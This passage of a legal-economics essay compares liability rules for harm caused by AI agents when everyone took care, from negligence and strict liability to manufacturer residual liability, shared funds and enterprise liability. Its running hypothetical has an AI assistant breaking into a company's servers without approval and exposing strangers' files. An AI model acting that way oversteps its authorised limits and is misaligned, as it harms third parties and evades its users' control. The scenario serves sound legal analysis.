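Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) quotes a Law Commission warning about "liability gaps" in which "no natural or legal person is liable". The Commission raised the possibility of one day giving advanced AI systems legal personality, so that victims could sue the AI itself. Legal personality alone would not compensate anyone, and *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) notes that critics have asked where an AI would get the money.

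Matthias's argument is more convincing about blame than about payment, because a loss can be paid for even when nobody is to blame. He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but he also described accidents that are nobody's fault, such as a technician losing a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm. He wrote that society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

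In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) denies that there is a responsibility gap. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they met the obligation. Answering means explaining what they did, acknowledging their part and sometimes apologising. On this view, many people may have to answer for an accident involving a self-driving lorry, including its engineers, testers and users, so the difficulty is that too many people are responsible.

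None of them necessarily owes money, though. Kiener separates answerability from strict liability, and his driver can avoid paying by showing that he took care. Arguing that they should pay requires a further premise, that anyone who knowingly runs an unpredictable system for their own benefit should bear the losses when it acts unexpectedly. Some members of IMDA's group came close to this premise when they argued that responsible development should not by itself free a firm from liability, because the firm went ahead knowing that agents were unpredictable. The group's paper also suggests considering whether those who benefit from an agent carry a matching share of its risk.

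This is a good reason to make almost anyone in the chain bear the loss before the strangers, who gained nothing from Alice's assistant. It doesn't help us choose between Alice, Y and the model's developer, who all gained something. It is also weaker for Z, which may earn money from customers whose agents read the files it hosts.

### Leaving the loss with the victim

When everyone took care, negligence law leaves the loss where it falls, so Z and the strangers would bear it. This is the cheapest rule to administer, because there is nothing to litigate once the defendants' care is clear. It also gives possible victims a reason to protect themselves, although the strangers could do little except keep their files somewhere else.

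*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* adds that strict liability can make customers pay for duplicate insurance. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If a firm is strictly liable, its own insurer covers the same injury, and the firm passes the cost on through higher prices. The argument is strongest for bodily injury and weaker for harms such as identity theft, where the victim may have no insurance to duplicate.

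Li and colleagues argue that no liability rule, even one that splits the residual loss, can give both sides the right incentives about how much activity to undertake. They would hold developers strictly liable only for risks that were predictable given the state of the art, because developers know most about their systems and can spread losses across customers. For unpredictable risks, they expect strict liability mostly to discourage useful work. They would hold operators strictly liable only for extremely dangerous uses.

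This proposal covers only part of the residual loss. The developer, however careful, would pay for harm from a well-known danger that is impossible to remove, but victims would still bear the loss when nobody could have predicted that kind of behaviour.

### Charging the authorising party

The law could instead make whoever set or accepted the autonomy level pay for the harm, whether or not the choice was careless. A business that pays for all the harm at every level has a reason to choose the level that is best for society, as the events firm's figures showed. Proof would also be fairly simple, because the claimant would need the settings and the log but not an expert's opinion on what a reasonable firm would have chosen.

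The rule works badly when the authorising party is an individual. Alice probably cannot pay $500,000, and such a remote risk is unlikely to have changed how she used her assistant. Developers could also exploit the rule by shipping an agent with every approval requirement switched on and a single button to turn them all off, knowing that most customers would press it. The customers would then be the authorising parties for a level of autonomy that the developer had expected them to choose.

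### Manufacturer residual liability

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) would make the manufacturer bear the loss. Under its *manufacturer residual liability* rule, anyone who was negligent, including the operator (the person using the robot), pays for the harm their negligence caused. If nobody else was negligent, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective. For an AI agent, the operator would be the deployer or the user.

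| | Operator careful | Operator negligent |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim careful** | Manufacturer pays | Operator pays |
| **Victim negligent** | Victim bears the loss | Depends on the local negligence rule |

When both the operator and the victim were careless, the operator pays if liability depends only on the operator's conduct. The victim bears the loss under contributory negligence, and the two share it under comparative fault.

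Operators stay careful because they owe nothing if they meet the standard of care, but are liable if they ignore the robot's alerts or use it for something it was not designed to do. Victims have a similar reason to be careful. The manufacturer must then expect to pay for the remaining accidents, which it can reduce only by making the robot safer.

In the model, expected harm is wzpL/r. Here w and z measure how much the operator and the victim do, p is the probability of an accident given their care, L is the loss, and r is what the manufacturer spends, including on safety research. The best amount of spending for society is the one at which the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm, which happens when wzpL/r² = 1. Suppose that wzpL is 100, with money in millions of dollars:

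| Spending on research | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 |

A manufacturer that pays for the harm bears the total cost, so it spends $10 million on research. One that pays for none of the harm bears only the cost in the first column, so it spends as little as it can. Guerra and colleagues doubt that negligence law could correct this, because a court would have to work out how much research was worth doing, and the manufacturer knows far more about that than the court does.

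The rule's weakness is that careful operators pay nothing for residual accidents, so they may use the robot too much. The manufacturer can correct this by charging for each use. If customers in the example ran 100 million tasks a year, a fee of ten cents a task would cover the $10 million of expected harm. A company that runs agents in the cloud can count tasks easily, and it could charge more for tasks that run without approval to cover their extra risk. If operators bore the loss instead, they would find it harder to give manufacturers a reason to make robots safer, because buyers cannot easily see how safe a robot is.

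The rule also changes who gathers the evidence. A victim can recover without proving that the operator was careless, but the manufacturer escapes liability if it can prove the operator was careless. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to build good logs into its product, but also to design them to make the operator look careless. Chan's work on medical AI shows that when records cannot distinguish the AI's error from a patient's failure to follow the treatment, a rule that makes the AI's provider pay also protects the patient from the loss caused by that failure.

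Guerra and colleagues exclude fully autonomous robots, over which no human has any control. Because these robots have no operator whose care matters, the rule reduces to strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was negligent. The exclusion would affect few of today's agents, because an operator's role can be as small as maintaining the robot, watching for its warnings and keeping it out of unsuitable conditions. Someone who only reads an agent's activity log and can press an off-switch would probably qualify as an operator.

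The rule's designers acknowledge that it is still a theoretical proposal. The argument about prices assumes a competitive market, but a few model developers supply most agents. The economic model also treats the manufacturer as a single firm, so it does not divide the loss between Y and the company that trained its AI model.

### Group liability and compensation funds

A group rule would let victims claim before that division is settled. In the version IMDA's group discussed, victims could claim against any of several firms, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. The law might require the firm with the most money, or the one closest to the incident, to pay first. That firm would then seek contributions from the others. Contributions usually depend on fault, but no firm is at fault here, so the firms would have to divide the loss by how much control each had or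 how much each gained.

Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes something closer to a fund for the largest losses. If one leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other leading developers would cover the rest. Suppose the damage was $30 billion and the developer could pay $10 billion. Three rivals with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would cover the remaining $20 billion by paying $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion. Friedman takes the idea from American guaranty associations, through which insurers cover a failed insurer's obligations.

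Apart from compensation, the main benefit is that each developer would have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety techniques with them. The strength of that reason would depend on how the law set each developer's share of the liability. Friedman suggests approximating each firm's riskiness from measures such as its computing power and its revenue from AI products. These measures track a firm's size better than its care, so a large, cautious developer might pay more towards a rival's disaster than a small, reckless one. They also don't account for the autonomy levels that customers choose.

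A fund can also weaken enforcement if it does not pay the victims. In 2020 Shavell proposed strict liability for accidents between automated vehicles, with damages going to the state. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would have no financial reason to sue, because they would not receive the money.

### The argument over strict liability

IMDA's group disagreed over whether strict liability suits agents. Supporters wanted victims to receive compensation without tracing a fault through the training, design and deployment of an opaque system. They also thought clear rules would give people more confidence in agents and encourage firms to limit what their products can do.

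Opponents feared open-ended liability. Harm from an agent can spread widely and unpredictably, whereas a burst reservoir floods the land below it, and firms may avoid a market in which they cannot estimate their losses. The objection is serious in Alice's case because the harm from leaked data depends on who finds it and what they do with it.

Another concern was that users would become careless if someone else always paid, but manufacturer residual liability largely meets it because careless users still have to pay. Opponents also complained that strict liability treats a firm that tested its agent thoroughly the same as one that did not. That is true after any single accident, but much less so over several years. If testing cuts a firm's break-ins from ten to two, its bill also falls by about 80%.

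The group considered several compromises, which would have very different effects on the people in Alice's story:

- *High-risk uses only*: a restaurant-booking assistant would probably not qualify, so Z and the strangers would receive nothing.
- *A cap on the amount*: a cap of $300,000 would leave $200,000 of the loss with the victims.
- *A limit by distance*: the group mentioned "one-hop" and "two-hop" limits. One hop might cover Z, whose servers the agent entered, but not the strangers whose files Z was storing.
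- *Consumer cases only*: Alice is a consumer and Z is a company, so the result would depend on whether the law looked at the agent's user or at its victim.

The group also discussed evidential presumptions, which would make it easier for claimants to prove their case. These would not help with a residual loss because, like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, they mainly affect firms that cannot show they took care, and in this case every firm can.

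### Logue's test for enterprise liability

Logue offers a more principled way to limit strict liability. Under *enterprise liability*, manufacturers and deployers would pay for all physical injuries arising out of the use of AI systems, regardless of fault. Logue would establish this through a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation, under which injured employees claim fixed benefits without proving that their employer was careless. An agency would decide claims using a schedule of benefits, and the scheme would replace ordinary lawsuits under state law.

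Logue asks what kind of risk remains after everyone has taken care, who can reduce it, and who can insure it. A surgical robot injuring one patient usually does not make another patient's injury more likely, so an insurer can spread the cost across many operations, and the manufacturer can add the premium to the price. To bear the loss, the enterprise must also be the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost among those who respond to liability, a group that in Logue's view excludes most consumers.

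Financial advice fails this test. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a sensible spread of shares and the whole market falls by a third. The adviser could not have prevented the loss, and no insurer can spread it because all the clients lose money at once. Logue would still hold the adviser liable for negligent advice, and strictly liable for failures of execution, such as buying 1,000 shares when the client ordered 100.

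The break-in at Z falls between the two categories. Its victims lost money but were not physically injured, so Logue's statute would not cover them. However, their loss came from an agent doing something nobody had asked it to do, which is closer to an execution failure than to a fall in share prices. Y or the model's developer could do most to prevent a repeat, and either could probably insure the risk as long as many agents built on the same model did not fail together. Logue's reasoning therefore gives some support for covering the victims, even though his line between physical and financial harm excludes them.

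### Who would pay for the break-in?

The table applies each rule to the $500,000 loss. It assumes the law allows claims for purely financial loss, which would require changing the law in many places.

| Rule | Who pays Z and the strangers |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Nobody |
| Li and colleagues' strict liability | The developer, if the state of the art made such a break-in predictable; otherwise nobody |
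| Authorising party pays | Alice or Y, depending on which autonomy level counts |
| Manufacturer residual liability | Y, the model's developer or both |
| Group liability | The firm that the law names to pay first, then the others by contribution |
| Friedman's shared liability | Nobody in the pool, because the loss is far too small |
| Logue's compensation statute | Nobody, because the injuries were not physical |

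The authorising-party rule gives no clear answer because the stated and actual levels of autonomy differed that night. Alice pays if the stated level counts, but if the actual level does, the better candidate is Y, whose software let the agent continue without her.

Suppose instead that Alice had raised the agent's autonomy level by turning off the approvals Y's software enforced, for errands where that was reasonable. Because she was not negligent, manufacturer residual liability would still make the manufacturer pay, while the authorising-party rule would make her pay. The manufacturer is the better choice, since Alice can neither absorb the loss nor do much to prevent it.

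If the events firm had turned the approvals off, the case for making it bear the loss would be stronger. It would profit from the faster work, and it could compare the risks of different settings and try to buy insurance. It should then bear the ordinary risks of the freedom it gave the agent, such as an unchecked booking that causes loss to an outsider. The manufacturer should still pay for harm caused by the agent's hidden tendency to break into servers.

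If the developer's default had raised the level of autonomy, the two rules would mostly give the same result. Alice technically accepts a default by leaving it alone, but she may never have seen the alternatives. The firm that chose the default should pay, including when it loosened the setting in an update. But an employer whose administrator reviewed the new default and kept it should share the loss, because it made a real choice.

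The choice is hardest when *neither could have known* that an agent might behave this way. Making Y liable cannot lead it to take a precaution that nobody had thought of, but it can affect how widely Y releases its agent, what it charges and how hard it looks for unfamiliar failures. Li and colleagues do not think these effects justify strict liability for unpredictable risks. They may be right about losses to Z, a company that can insure against its own downtime and include the cost in its prices. The strangers have a stronger claim to compensation because they had no part in the agent's use and little chance to protect themselves.

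One compromise would make the manufacturer liable up to a cap, with individuals paid before companies. With a cap of $300,000, the strangers would recover their full $200,000 and Z would recover $100,000 of its $300,000 loss. The case for the cap would weaken after the first such break-in became public, because other manufacturers could then test for the behaviour and include its cost in their prices.
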